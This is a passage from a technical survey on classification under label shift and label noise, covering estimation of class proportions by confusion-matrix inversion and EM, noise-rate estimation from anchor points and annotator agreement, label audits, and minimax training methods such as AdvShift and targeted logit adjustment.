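For two classes, the last condition only requires the classifier to flag ill and healthy patients at different rates. With three or more, it can fail in less obvious ways. Suppose patients with a third disease receive the same spread of predictions as an equal mix of flu and pneumonia patients. Ten extra patients with the third disease would then look the same as five extra with flu and five with pneumonia. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition that no class's distribution of outputs may be a linear combination of the others'.

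The estimate also becomes unreliable when the matrix is almost singular (not invertible). With 1,000 new patients, the share that A flags has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and dividing by 0.65 raises this to 1.7 points for p. A poor classifier might flag 30% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. If it flags 26% of the new patients, the estimate of p is 20%, but its standard error is about 28 points because the division is now by 0.05. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that small errors in the matrix matter as well. If the poor classifier really flagged 27% of healthy patients, the estimate would be −33%.

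Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of a version of the matrix that also includes the old class proportions. Their algorithm makes no correction if σ is below a chosen threshold, and replaces negative estimates with zero. They also suggest merging classes that the classifier cannot tell apart, which loses the separate proportions of those classes but keeps the estimates for the other classes accurate.

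### Using the scores as well

A flag treats a patient with a 51% chance of illness the same as one with a 99% chance. Saerens and colleagues use the scores themselves, with a procedure called *expectation-maximisation* (EM):

1. Start with the old class proportions as the estimate.
2. Correct every new patient's probabilities for the estimated proportions, using the formula from the last section.
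3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

If the scores are accurate, no round lowers the likelihood, which is the probability of the new inputs under the estimated proportions. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum, but Garg and colleagues note that the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also global.

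Suppose 10% of patients at the old hospital were ill. Of the patients A flagged there, 61% were ill, compared with 3.4% of the rest. If A now flags 15% of patients, the first three rounds of EM give 12.0%, 13.4% and 14.2%, and the estimate settles at 15.4%. Inversion gives the same answer because A provides only two different scores.

EM is usually more precise than confusion-matrix inversion when it uses finer scores. In experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues found that EM's mean squared error could be two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. When they gave EM only the information in the confusion matrix, the two methods performed similarly. They conclude that inversion is less precise because it discards information, not because EM has a better objective.

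But EM needs accurate scores. Suppose half the new patients are ill, and A outputs probabilities of 90% and 1% where the old hospital's figures were 61% and 3.4%. EM then converges to about 40%, no matter how many patients the clinic sees, while inversion still gives 50% because it uses only the flags. Garg and colleagues prove that EM converges to the true proportions if the classifier is *canonically calibrated* and the confusion matrix built from its probabilities is invertible. A classifier is canonically calibrated if, among examples given the same list of class probabilities, the actual class shares match the list.

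Neural networks rarely meet this standard without adjustment. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, makes all predictions more or less confident by a single factor. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that on CIFAR-10, the average prediction after temperature scaling still differed systematically from the true class proportions, even without label shift. Adding a separate constant for each class reduces this bias, and Garg and colleagues used this method in their experiments.

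Saerens and colleagues tested both methods with small neural networks trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. The table shows the results on one artificial data set (Ringnorm) and three medical ones. The last four columns give the accuracy on the new population without correction, after correction with each of the two estimates, and after correction with the true share.

| Data | True share | EM estimate | Inversion estimate | No correction | EM | Inversion | True share known |
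|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Even a rough estimate of the proportions recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the comparison is probably unfair to inversion, because Saerens and colleagues measured the confusion rates on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new cases. Understated error rates push the estimate towards 50%, as happened on Ringnorm. Lipton and colleagues avoid this problem by training the classifier on half the labelled data and measuring its confusion matrix on the other half.

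In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a method that relies less on calibration. It first counts the predicted classes of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the other cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the counts so far, and adds the most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects every case using the resulting proportions and counts again. They report that it consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

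Those data sets suit this method because almost every picture clearly belongs to one class. Among 100 patients who each have a 30% chance of illness, about 30 are ill, but counting each patient's most probable class would find none. EM would add up the chances and get 30. The new method may therefore work better for image recognition than for diagnosis from ambiguous symptoms.

### Has anything else changed?

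Both methods produce an estimate even if the label-shift assumption is false. Some tests check whether the proportions have changed, but not whether the assumption holds. Saerens and colleagues compare the likelihood of the new data under the old and the estimated proportions. On Ringnorm, this test was significant in all ten runs at each of the eight changed proportions and in none at the unchanged one. Lipton and colleagues compare the classifier's outputs on old and new data, which differ under label shift only if the proportions have changed. But a new scanner could also change the outputs, and neither test would show whether the scanner or the proportions were responsible.

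Lipton and colleagues also check the label shift assumption. If it holds, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes. They weight each old example by its class's estimated new share divided by its old share, then compare the weighted old inputs with the new ones. They use a kernel two-sample test, which measures the distance between the averages of many features at once. If the distance is much larger than sampling error can explain, something other than the class proportions has changed.

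A single flag rarely allows such a check, because any flagged share between 5% and 70% fits classifier A with some value of p. The breast-lesion classifier that moved from Duke to Emory flagged 83% of malignant cases and 43% of benign ones at Duke, and 88% of all cases at Emory. Inversion gives a malignant share of 112% at Emory, where the true share was 26%. The impossible figure is a warning, but the 83% came from only 36 cases, so sampling error alone could explain the excess over 100%. A doctor would reject the estimate anyway, knowing that most of the clinic's lesions are not cancer.

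Even a thorough comparison of inputs can miss a breach. If a new scanner makes some healthy patients' images look exactly like those of ill patients, the new inputs are still a mixture of the old classes, and illness just seems more common. Only diagnosing some of the new patients would reveal the mistake.

The clinic may also have no new patients to learn from when it trains the classifier. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) point out that unlabelled data from where a classifier will be used are not always available, and that the class proportions in a vehicle-detection camera's images may change continuously as the camera crosses a city. In such cases, training has to allow for a range of proportions.

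### Noise rates from the clearest cases

Estimates of noise rates have to start from the records, because data on unlabelled patients don't show how often clerks make mistakes. As before, m is the share of ill patients recorded as healthy and f is the share of healthy patients recorded as ill. A patient whose true chance of illness is c is recorded as ill with probability f + (1 − m − f)c. This equals f for someone who is certainly healthy and 1 − m for someone who is certainly ill.

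An *anchor point* is an input whose true class is certain. If people with a particular test result never have the disease, but 5% of them are recorded as ill, then f is 5%. The clinic does not need to know which patients are anchor points. It can train a model to predict the recorded label and take the lowest and highest predicted chances of "ill", which give f and 1 − m. With m = 20% and f = 5%, these would be 5% and 80%.

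The estimates are wrong if no anchor points exist. Suppose the clearest healthy cases still have a 4% chance of illness, and the clearest ill cases a 90% chance. The chance of being recorded as ill then ranges from 8% to 72.5%, so the clinic would conclude that f is 8% and m is 27.5%. If 12.5% of its patients are recorded as ill, it would calculate a true share of 7.0% instead of 10%. The extremes are also hard to measure, because the lowest of thousands of imprecise predictions is likely too low.

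*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives a slightly weaker condition called *mutual irreducibility*, which requires that neither class's distribution of inputs is a mixture containing some of the other's. Some inputs must make illness arbitrarily close to certain, and others must do the same for health, but no input has to make either fully certain. Two bell curves with different means and equal variances meet the condition. If one curve is wider, the condition fails, because the wider curve dominates in both tails and no input makes the narrower class arbitrarily close to certain.

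Their other condition limits the total noise. The share of healthy patients among those recorded as ill and the share of ill patients among those recorded as healthy must add up to less than 100%. In the faulty clinic records, these shares are 36% and about 2%. Without this limit, the records would fit equally well if "ill" meant healthy and "healthy" meant ill.

The clinic with the blood test illustrates the effect of the conditions. Its records list 74% of test-positive patients and 10% of test-negative patients as ill. The table includes the two explanations of these records given earlier and a third based on mutual irreducibility.

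| Assumption | f | m | Truly ill, test-positive | Truly ill, test-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records are correct | 0% | 0% | 74% | 10% |
| Both rates are equal, and no test-negative patient is ill | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Mutual irreducibility | 10% | 26% | 100% | 0% |

Blanchard and colleagues prove that whenever the two recorded classes differ, exactly one explanation meets both of their conditions, and it is the one with the most total noise. Such an explanation always exists, so no records can show that the conditions are false. If the blood-test records were perfect, a clinic that assumed mutual irreducibility would wrongly conclude that clerks miss a quarter of ill patients.

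They defend this choice with another theorem, about rules for removing noise that work on every pair of different recorded classes. Such a rule must treat the two classes alike, and its estimated rates must not jump when the true rates change slightly. If two classes that count as clean under the rule are slightly contaminated, it must also recover them. Only mutual irreducibility meets all these requirements. This makes it a natural default when nothing else is known, but it does not show that every test-positive patient is ill. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether there are near-certain cases of both illness and health.

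### Asking more than one annotator

Unlike a single label, several labels for the same case show how often annotators agree, which can be enough to estimate the noise rate without knowing any true labels. Suppose two annotators each make random errors at rate η, independently of each other and of the class. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η)² + η². If they agree on 82% of cases and are right more often than not, η is 10%.

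If the noise rates differ between classes and annotators, two annotators are not enough. Their labels form four patterns, whose frequencies sum to 1 and so provide three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of ill patients and two noise rates for each annotator. Three annotators provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is enough to find all the rates if the annotators' errors are independent within each class and each annotator is better than chance.

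The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's *kappa*, which Gala gives as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ). Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators each call 10% of patients ill, they would agree on 82% of patients by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. If every annotator gives the same wrong label to one image in ten and the correct label to the rest, agreement is perfect and the estimated noise rate is zero, although 10% of the labels are wrong. Shared mistakes are likely when annotators work from the same blurred image or, like the occupation coders at a single institute, follow the same unwritten rules.

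### When the noise varies with the input

The methods for estimating rates from single labels need the rates to be the same for every input in a class. If the rates vary with the input, the recorded share at each input x is

r(x) = f(x) + [1 − m(x) − f(x)]·c(x).

Unlimited records would determine r(x), but the right side of the equation has three unknowns. If 74% of patients with a certain X-ray are recorded as ill, the records may be correct, or all the patients may be ill and clerks may miss 26% of them. An anchor point no longer helps with other inputs, because its noise rate may differ from theirs. The rates are therefore not identifiable without further assumptions.

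Upper limits on the noise rates still restrict the true chance of illness to a range. If neither rate can exceed 20% for this X-ray, that chance is between 67.5% and 92.5%. Repeated annotation can identify the rates for one kind of input at a time if the errors are independent, but this requires several labels for each of many similar cases.

### Two unknowns in one number

When both the class proportions and the noise rates are unknown, each makes the other harder to estimate. Suppose 12% of a clinic's patients are recorded as ill. The clinic knows only that f is between 0 and 5%, and m between 0 and 20%. By the same formula as for the earlier faulty records, the true share is

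p = (0.12 − f) / (1 − m − f).

| | m = 0% | m = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| f = 5% | 7.4% | 9.3% |

The true share could be anywhere from 7.4% to 15%. With 1,000 records, sampling error widens this range to between 5.2% and 17.5%, using a 95% confidence interval for the recorded share. A million records would bring it to between 7.3% and 15.1%, but no amount of further records of the same kind could make it narrower than 7.4% to 15%.

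The false-positive rate f matters more here, although its range is only a quarter as wide. If the clinic learned that m was exactly 10%, the range for p would still be 8.2% to 13.3%. If it learned instead that f was exactly 2%, the range would shrink to between 10.2% and 12.8%. Most patients are healthy, so even a small error rate among them produces many false records.

Label noise can also distort the estimate of a shift. Suppose the old hospital measures A's rates against its own faulty records, in which 36% of patients recorded as ill are healthy. A then appears to flag 46.6% of ill patients and 6.5% of healthy ones. If the new clinic uses these figures when A flags 15% of its patients, it estimates that 21.2% of them are ill instead of 15.4%. The clinic could correct this estimate if it knew the old noise rates. If it knows only a range for each, the new proportions are uncertain too,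 and collecting more unlabelled patients would not remove that uncertainty.

### What a label audit can measure

The most direct way to narrow the range is to check some of the labels. Suppose the clinic with 12% recorded as ill re-diagnoses 200 random patients recorded as ill and 200 recorded as healthy. It finds that 156 of the first group and 2 of the second are truly ill. The estimated true share is then

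0.12 × 0.78 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 10.2%,

with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 13%. The same figures put f at about 3% and m at about 9%. These 400 checks do more than a million unchecked records could. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the recorded-healthy group, where just two errors stand for 88% of all patients, so any further checks should go there.

Real audits are usually less conclusive. In one published in 2021, a dermatologist checked 504 clinical skin photographs drawn at random from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection and judged 3.4% of them, about 17 images, to be wrongly labelled. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 5% for the error rate in the whole collection. According to Gala's quotation from the audit, a second dermatologist examined the same sample and confirmed the error rate. However, two experts can agree on a rate without rejecting the same images, so this is weaker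 evidence than agreement on each image.

The larger doubt concerns the images whose labels the dermatologist could neither confirm nor reject. Besides the 19.2% that needed further tests, 6.3% resembled the labelled condition without clearly showing it, and 2.0% fell into an "other" category. If every label that the photograph did not clearly support were wrong, the error rate would be 31%. That is very unlikely, but looking at the photographs again cannot rule it out, because they do not contain the necessary information. A biopsy could have settled many of these cases. Seventeen errors are also too few to estimate a separate noise rate for each skin condition, let alone the full transition matrix that the loss corrections require.

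An error rate also depends on what counts as a correct label. ImageNet has one class called "missile" and another called "projectile, missile", and a picture in either could reasonably belong to the other. Gala cites a 2020 study in which ImageNet annotators gave significantly different answers when choosing the right class for a picture than when picking out all the pictures of a given class. An auditor who uses one of these tasks to check labels collected with the other will count some disagreements caused by the change of task as mistakes. The clinic's re-diagnoses are easier to interpret, as long as the second diagnosis is more reliable than the first and whoever makes it does not see the original record.

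## How is a classifier trained when class proportions stay unknown?

A clinic cannot estimate its class proportions in advance if it has no new patients yet, or if the proportions keep changing. It can still try to train one classifier that does tolerably well at all the proportions it might meet. Most training methods for this assume label shift and alternate between two steps. They fit a classifier to guessed proportions, then move the guess towards proportions at which that classifier does worse.

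### The least favourable proportions

Suppose a clinic flags every patient whose blood marker exceeds a threshold. The marker follows a normal distribution in each class, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among healthy patients, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 among ill ones. The table shows the best threshold for three shares of ill patients.

| Share of ill patients in training | Best threshold | False alarms | Missed illness | Error at 10% ill | Error at 50% ill | Worst error at any share |
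|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.41 | 0.8% | 58.2% | 6.5% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 1.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 13.2% | 23.0% | 35.2% |
| 66.7% | 0.67 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |

The error of a fixed classifier is linear in the class proportions, so each threshold gives a straight line on a graph of error against the share of patients who are ill. The lowest error that any threshold can reach at each share forms a curve. This curve is zero when no patients are ill, because flagging nobody makes no mistakes, and zero when all are ill, because flagging everybody makes none. It peaks at 25.2% when two-thirds of patients are ill.

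The curve is concave, meaning it never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. If we pool equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, one with 10% ill and the other with 50%, then 30% of the pooled patients are ill. Using one threshold for all of them cannot give a lower error than using the best threshold for each hospital, so the lowest error at 30% is at least the average of the lowest errors at 10% and 50%. The same argument applies to the Bayes risk, which is the lowest risk any classifier can achieve. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues also draw this curve, but they call it "convex" where the usual term is "concave".

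The line for each threshold in the table touches the curve at its own training share and stays above it elsewhere. The line that touches the curve at its peak is flat, so that classifier has the same error on ill and healthy patients. No other threshold has a lower worst-case error, because every threshold has an error of at least 25.2% when two-thirds of patients are ill. The *minimax classifier*, which has the lowest worst-case risk, is therefore usually the Bayes classifier for the *least favourable proportions*, where the Bayes risk is highest.

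Training on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, a common precaution, doesn't produce the minimax classifier. In the example, the resulting threshold misses 35.2% of ill patients because illness is harder to recognise than health. With three or more classes, the minimax classifier need not have the same error on every class. An easy class may have a share of zero in the least favourable proportions, and its error can then be lower than the others'.

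### When the curve has a corner

The peak of the curve can also be a sharp corner. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give an example with a single input and two overlapping classes. In class 0, 80% of cases cluster around 0 and 20% around 2. In class 1, 20% cluster around 1 and 80% around 3. Each cluster is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares several rules for choosing between the classes.

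| Rule | Error on class 0 | Error on class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 above 0.87 | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| Class 1 above 2.13 | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Class 1 above 1.5 | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Toss a coin to choose between 0.87 and 2.13 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Class 1 between 0.87 and 1.5 and above 2.13 | 14.0% | 14.0% |

The least favourable proportions are equal shares of the two classes. At those proportions, the thresholds 0.87 and 2.13 tie for the lowest error, 15.5%. An algorithm that trains only for the least favourable proportions will return one of them, and its error could be as high as 23.1% at other proportions. The single threshold with the lowest worst-case error is 1.5, but choosing at random between 0.87 and 2.13 for each example lowers the worst-case error further.

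Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues do not recommend randomising in practice. They found no such corners in their simulations, and suggest that a corner may mean the classifier is too simple for the data. That is true here, since the rule with three cut-offs uses no randomness and does better than the coin toss.

### When does regret give a different answer?

With 0-1 loss and no limits on the class proportions, minimising worst-case regret gives the same classifier as minimising worst-case risk. As the class proportions vary, regret is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it is highest at an extreme, where every patient belongs to the same class. Always predicting that class would make no mistakes there, so the lowest achievable risk is zero and regret equals risk, which is the class-conditional error.

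The two objectives can differ when correct decisions have different costs. In a direct-marketing problem that Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested, contacting a household that does not buy insurance costs 1, contacting a buyer earns 17, and contacting nobody costs nothing. If there might be no buyers at all, the company can only rule out a loss by contacting nobody. Minimising worst-case regret also counts the profit lost by missing buyers.

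They trained small neural networks on eight data sets. For four of these, the table shows the highest regret over all class proportions, in units of cost. "Rebalanced" means training as if all classes were equally common.

| Data | Ordinary training | Rebalanced | Minimax | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance buyers | 2.78 | 0.99 | 16.32 | 0.92 |
| Blocks on a printed page | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
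| DNA sequences | 0.34 | 0.53 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

On the insurance data, the minimax classifier missed about 96% of the possible profit from buyers. The minimax-regret classifier missed about 5%, but contacted 87% of non-buyers. About 6% of the households were buyers, so these figures imply an average profit per household of about 0.15 for minimax regret and 0.02 for minimax. Ordinary training would earn about 0.14, so guarding against regret did not reduce average profit on this data. On the digits, all correct decisions had the same loss, and the two robust methods had identical results. Rebalancing gave a higher worst-case regret than ordinary training on three of the eight data sets.

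The two objectives also differ under 0-1 loss if the proportions are known to lie within a range. Suppose the clinic with the blood marker knows that between 5% and 50% of its patients are ill. The lowest achievable error rises throughout this range, so minimising worst-case risk leads to the best threshold for a share of 50%, where the error is 23.0%. If only 5% are ill, this threshold has an error of 12.0%, although another threshold could achieve 3.5%. Minimising worst-case regret leads to a threshold of 1.83, which raises the error to 25.0% when 50% are ill but lowers it to 5.5% when 5% are ill.

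To find such classifiers, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues start from the class proportions in the training data. After each pass through the data, their algorithm measures the network's average loss on each class and subtracts the loss of a perfect decision. It multiplies the shares of classes whose excess loss is above average by an exponential factor greater than 1, reduces the other shares, and rescales them all to sum to 1. If a class's share doubles, its examples have twice as much influence on the network in the next pass. If the proportions have limits, a penalty keeps the algorithm from crossing them.

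Using known limits on the class proportions in training can matter more than choosing a robust objective. On an Australian credit data set, ordinary training had a highest regret of 0.03 within the limits. A network trained to minimise regret over all proportions reached 0.64 within them, because its training also covered proportions that could not occur. Training with the limits reduced this to 0.03.

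### Limits for each class

Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2020), in *Minimax Classifier with Box Constraint on the Priors*, let experts set a lower and an upper limit for each class's share. The method searches the box formed by these limits for the least favourable proportions. The classifier first divides every numerical input into a small number of ranges, so there are only finitely many possible kinds of patient.

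Suppose a test can be negative, borderline or positive, with the probabilities below.

| Result | Healthy patients | Ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 70% | 10% |
| Borderline | 20% | 30% |
| Positive | 10% | 60% |

If a share p of patients are ill, the best rule picks the more probable class for each result t. The Bayes risk is therefore

V(p) = Σ min{(1 − p)·P(t | healthy), p·P(t | ill)},

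where the sum runs over the three results. Between 14% and 40% ill, the best rule flags only positive patients, with 10% false alarms and 40% missed illness. From 40% to 87.5%, it also flags borderline patients, which raises false alarms to 30% and lowers missed illness to 10%. V(p) consists of straight segments that meet in corners, and the peak is a corner at p = 40%, where the risk is 22%.

Because V is concave, any local peak is also the global one, so a simple uphill search can find it. The slope at p is the rate of missed illness minus the rate of false alarms. At the corners, any value between the slopes on either side will do, and such a value is called a *subgradient*. A *projected subgradient* search repeats four steps:

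1. Find the best rule for the current proportions.
2. Measure its class-conditional risks.
3. Increase the shares of classes with a high risk and reduce the others.
4. If the result is outside the box, replace it with the nearest point inside.

The steps must get smaller over time, or the search may keep jumping back and forth across a corner. With no limits on p, the search converges to 40%, and keeping the error at 22% for every possible share of ill patients requires flagging borderline patients at random 60% of the time. If experts are sure that between 5% and 30% of patients are ill, the search stops at 30%. The clinic then flags only positive patients, with no randomness, and the error is at most 19% within those limits.

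*Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* proves that the search converges and bounds how fast. It also uses a clustering algorithm to group cases that have both numerical and categorical inputs. Some grouping is unavoidable because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The method solves the minimax problem for the groups and ignores any differences within them.

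Later work extends the approach to larger problems. In *Multiclass Minimax Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Gilet, Guyomard and colleagues apply minimax training to deep networks, whose accuracy can differ widely between classes. Their *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* (2024) reports that a criterion based on a smooth substitute for the minimum scales well to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Madrigal, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use the discrete minimax classifier for problems where an example can have several labels.

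### AdvShift and its KL ball

With a thousand classes, nobody can set sensible limits for each one. Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of the vehicle-detection camera, instead limit the overall distance between the training proportions and the new ones. Their algorithm, AdvShift, minimises the worst-case loss over all class proportions π in a KL ball around the training proportions p. It starts with equal proportions and repeats these steps:

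1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Multiply each example's effect on the network by π(y)/p(y), the ratio of its class's current share to its training share, and update the network as usual.
3. Estimate each class's loss from the batch.
4. If π is outside the ball, pull it back towards p. With their settings, this replaces each share by the square root of π(y)·p(y).
5. Multiply each share by an exponential factor that increases with the class's loss, then rescale the shares to sum to 1.

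Pulling π back only approximates the nearest point in the ball, but it takes almost no time. Zhang and colleagues found that computing the exact point took more than a minute for a thousand classes, so 100,000 updates would take over two months. A batch contains few or no examples of most classes, which makes the estimated losses very noisy. To stabilise training, they cap the losses at 2 in these estimates and add a small constant to the class shares to keep them away from zero.

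The main text defines the ball with the KL divergence Σ p(y)·log[p(y)/π(y)], which averages the log ratio under the training proportions. The update uses the opposite direction. The geometric mean in step 4 comes from minimising Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/p(y)], and the proof of the update uses this second formula. AdvShift therefore uses the same direction as the ball described earlier.

The difference is large when there are many classes. With a thousand equally common classes and a radius of 0.1, the stated ball allows one class to grow to about 10% of the population, while the ball in the update allows only about 4%. A class can also disappear under the update's ball, but not under the stated one. The update's formula is the one to use when choosing a radius for AdvShift.

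Zhang and colleagues tested AdvShift on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. After ordinary training, the network's average error was about 24%, but its error on some classes was about 80%. The three worst classes (cassette players, maillots and water jugs) had equal numbers of training pictures, and some other high-error classes were common in the training set. Correcting for class size would therefore not solve the problem.

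They compared AdvShift with ordinary training, with equal class weights and with an algorithm by Mohri and colleagues that minimises the loss of the worst class without restricting the class proportions to a KL ball. They trained each method ten times, then looked for the class proportions within a given KL distance that produced the highest error. Compared with ordinary training, AdvShift reduced this worst-case error by about 8 points on training pictures but only about 2.5 points on validation pictures. A ball radius of 0.1 worked best, and training became unstable with larger radii. The method of Mohri and colleagues either changed the class proportions too slowly to help or failed to train properly.

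A reduction of 2.5 points is small compared with the gap between 24% and 80%. It is also hard to measure, because each ImageNet class has only 50 validation pictures and some classes score worst partly because their samples were unlucky. The paper's main text describes choosing the worst proportions separately for each network, but an appendix describes choosing them for the ordinary network. The second procedure would favour AdvShift, because some of the ordinary network's worst results would be due to bad luck on those pictures, which another network might not share.

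Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with fixed class weights, set to the worst-case proportions for the ordinary network. This did not reduce error on hard classes as much as AdvShift did, and it made performance on easy classes significantly worse. They suggest that training works poorly if it emphasizes hard classes from the start. On CIFAR-100, AdvShift improved on ordinary training more clearly, and the algorithm of Mohri and colleagues eventually matched it for large shifts. The network in that experiment was too small to fit its training data perfectly, which matters because class weights can lose their effect once a network fits its data perfectly.

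### Why class weights fade

Suppose every healthy patient in a training set has a marker value x of 0 and every ill patient a value of 1, with equal numbers of each. The classifier gives each patient a score of a·x + b and flags those with a positive score. The target population has nine ill patients for every healthy one, so each ill patient gets nine times the weight of a healthy one in training. A lower threshold on x would help catch new ill patients with values somewhat below 0.5.

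The table shows the threshold that minimises the logistic loss for a given slope a. The last column is for logit adjustment, which adds a constant to the scores during training instead of weighting the losses.

| Slope a | No correction | Class weights | Logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The two groups are perfectly separable, so training can always reduce the loss by making the slope steeper. As the slope increases, the loss approaches zero whatever the class weights, and the weighted threshold returns to 0.50. Class weights can therefore work well for a small model but do little for a network that fits all its training data.

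Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, cite a 2019 paper by Byrd and Lipton for this fading effect and replace the weights with *targeted logit adjustment*. During training, they add

τ·log(training share / target share)

to the network's output for each class, then leave it out when the classifier is in use. In the example, with τ = 1, this adds −0.59 for illness and 1.61 for health. The network has to give ill patients a score 2.2 higher to reach the same loss as before. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this has the same effect as the posterior correction for new class proportions. The difference from ordinary logit adjustment is that the target changes during training instead of staying at equal shares.

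In the table, the effect of the adjustment can fade too, although Choi and Seo write that it "fixes the vanishing effect" of the weights. The adjustment moves the threshold only about twice as far as the weights do, and both effects shrink as the slope grows. Their proof that the adjustment gives the right probabilities assumes that ordinary training gives the right probabilities for the training proportions, which is not true of a network that has memorised its labels. In practice, training stops at a finite slope, and they use values of τ up to 2.25 to strengthen the adjustment.

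### Updating the proportions for rare classes

A network that fits all its training examples has zero training error on every class, so those errors cannot show which class needs more weight. Choi and Seo therefore hold out 20% of the training examples to update the target proportions. For a class with 50 examples, the held-out set contains ten. If the network misclassifies 80% of such a class, the error rate estimated from those ten examples has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. An exponential update, like those of Alaiz-Rodríguez and AdvShift, uses the estimated errors or losses directly, so this noise affects the new proportions.

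Their alternative, *linear ascent*, uses only the ranking of the classes. It finds the M classes with the highest error and moves every share a small fraction α of the way towards a population made up equally of those classes:

new share = old share + α·(1/M − old share)

for the M worst classes, while every other share shrinks by the fraction α. With α = 0.01 and M = 1, a class that starts at 10% and is always the worst reaches 67% after a hundred updates. Whether its estimated error is 70% or 90% makes no difference, as long as it ranks highest.

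Choi and Seo calculated how often this ranking would be right for a network with errors of 67% to 96% on five rare classes. With 16 examples per class and M = 3, the three selected classes would include the true worst class more than 99% of the time. But one of their hardest experiments used M = 1 and only ten examples of each rare class. With those settings and the same error rates, the method would select the true worst class only about 56% of the time. The mistake may not matter much, because the method would usually select another rare class with a high error instead.

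They also prove that linear ascent eventually gets close to the least favourable proportions. For K classes and M = 1, the lowest reachable risk at the chosen proportions is guaranteed to be within 2√2·K√K·α of its highest value. With ten classes and α = 0.01, this bound is 0.89, which is almost no guarantee for an error rate between 0 and 1, so evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

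### Worst-class and average accuracy

Choi and Seo trained ResNet-32, a smaller image-recognition network, on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with many pictures removed. In the "step" versions, half the classes are rare. In the "long-tailed" versions, class size falls gradually from the most common class to the rarest. The table headings give the size of the rarest class as a percentage of the most common one. Each cell shows accuracy on the worst class, then average accuracy over all classes, from five runs.

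| Training | CIFAR-10, step, 1% | CIFAR-10, long-tailed, 1% | CIFAR-100, step, 10% | CIFAR-100, long-tailed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 3.2% / 56.8% | 35.6% / 66.1% | 5.6% / 48.6% | 9.8% / 49.9% |
| Logit adjustment for equal shares | 41.7% / 72.2% | 56.0% / 74.3% | 13.0% / 51.9% | 16.8% / 50.8% |
| Class weights with exponential updates | 27.4% / 64.5% | 49.7% / 69.5% | 0.2% / 8.8% | 9.8% / 36.8% |
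| Targeted logit adjustment with linear ascent | 51.5% / 65.9% | 59.8% / 70.8% | 16.0% / 47.1% | 19.2% / 43.1% |

The new method had the highest worst-class accuracy in all four columns, even when compared with seven methods not shown here. Its average accuracy was 3.5 to 7.7 points lower than that of logit adjustment for equal shares. Its strongest result was on the step version of CIFAR-10, where worst-class accuracy rose by almost ten points. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 100 test pictures, so a gain of three points means three more pictures classified correctly in the worst class.

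Most of the gain over earlier minimax training came from replacing class weights with targeted logit adjustment. On the step version of CIFAR-10, linear ascent with class weights reached 25.0% accuracy on the worst class, slightly less than exponential updates with class weights. Targeted logit adjustment reached 43.7% with exponential updates and 51.5% with linear ascent. In a separate comparison using linear ascent, the same replacement raised accuracy on cats from 22.4% to 65.0% but lowered accuracy on dogs from 74.6% to 59.4%.

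When the rare classes had more pictures, a standard method was sometimes enough. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 whose rarest class was 10% as large as the most common one, ordinary cross-entropy reached 72.5% accuracy on the worst class, compared with 74.5% for Choi and Seo's method. A loss that requires a larger margin for rare classes, combined with class weights late in training, reached 76.9%. Its average accuracy was 86.0%, about five points higher than that of Choi and Seo's method.

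## How is a classifier trained when label noise stays unknown?

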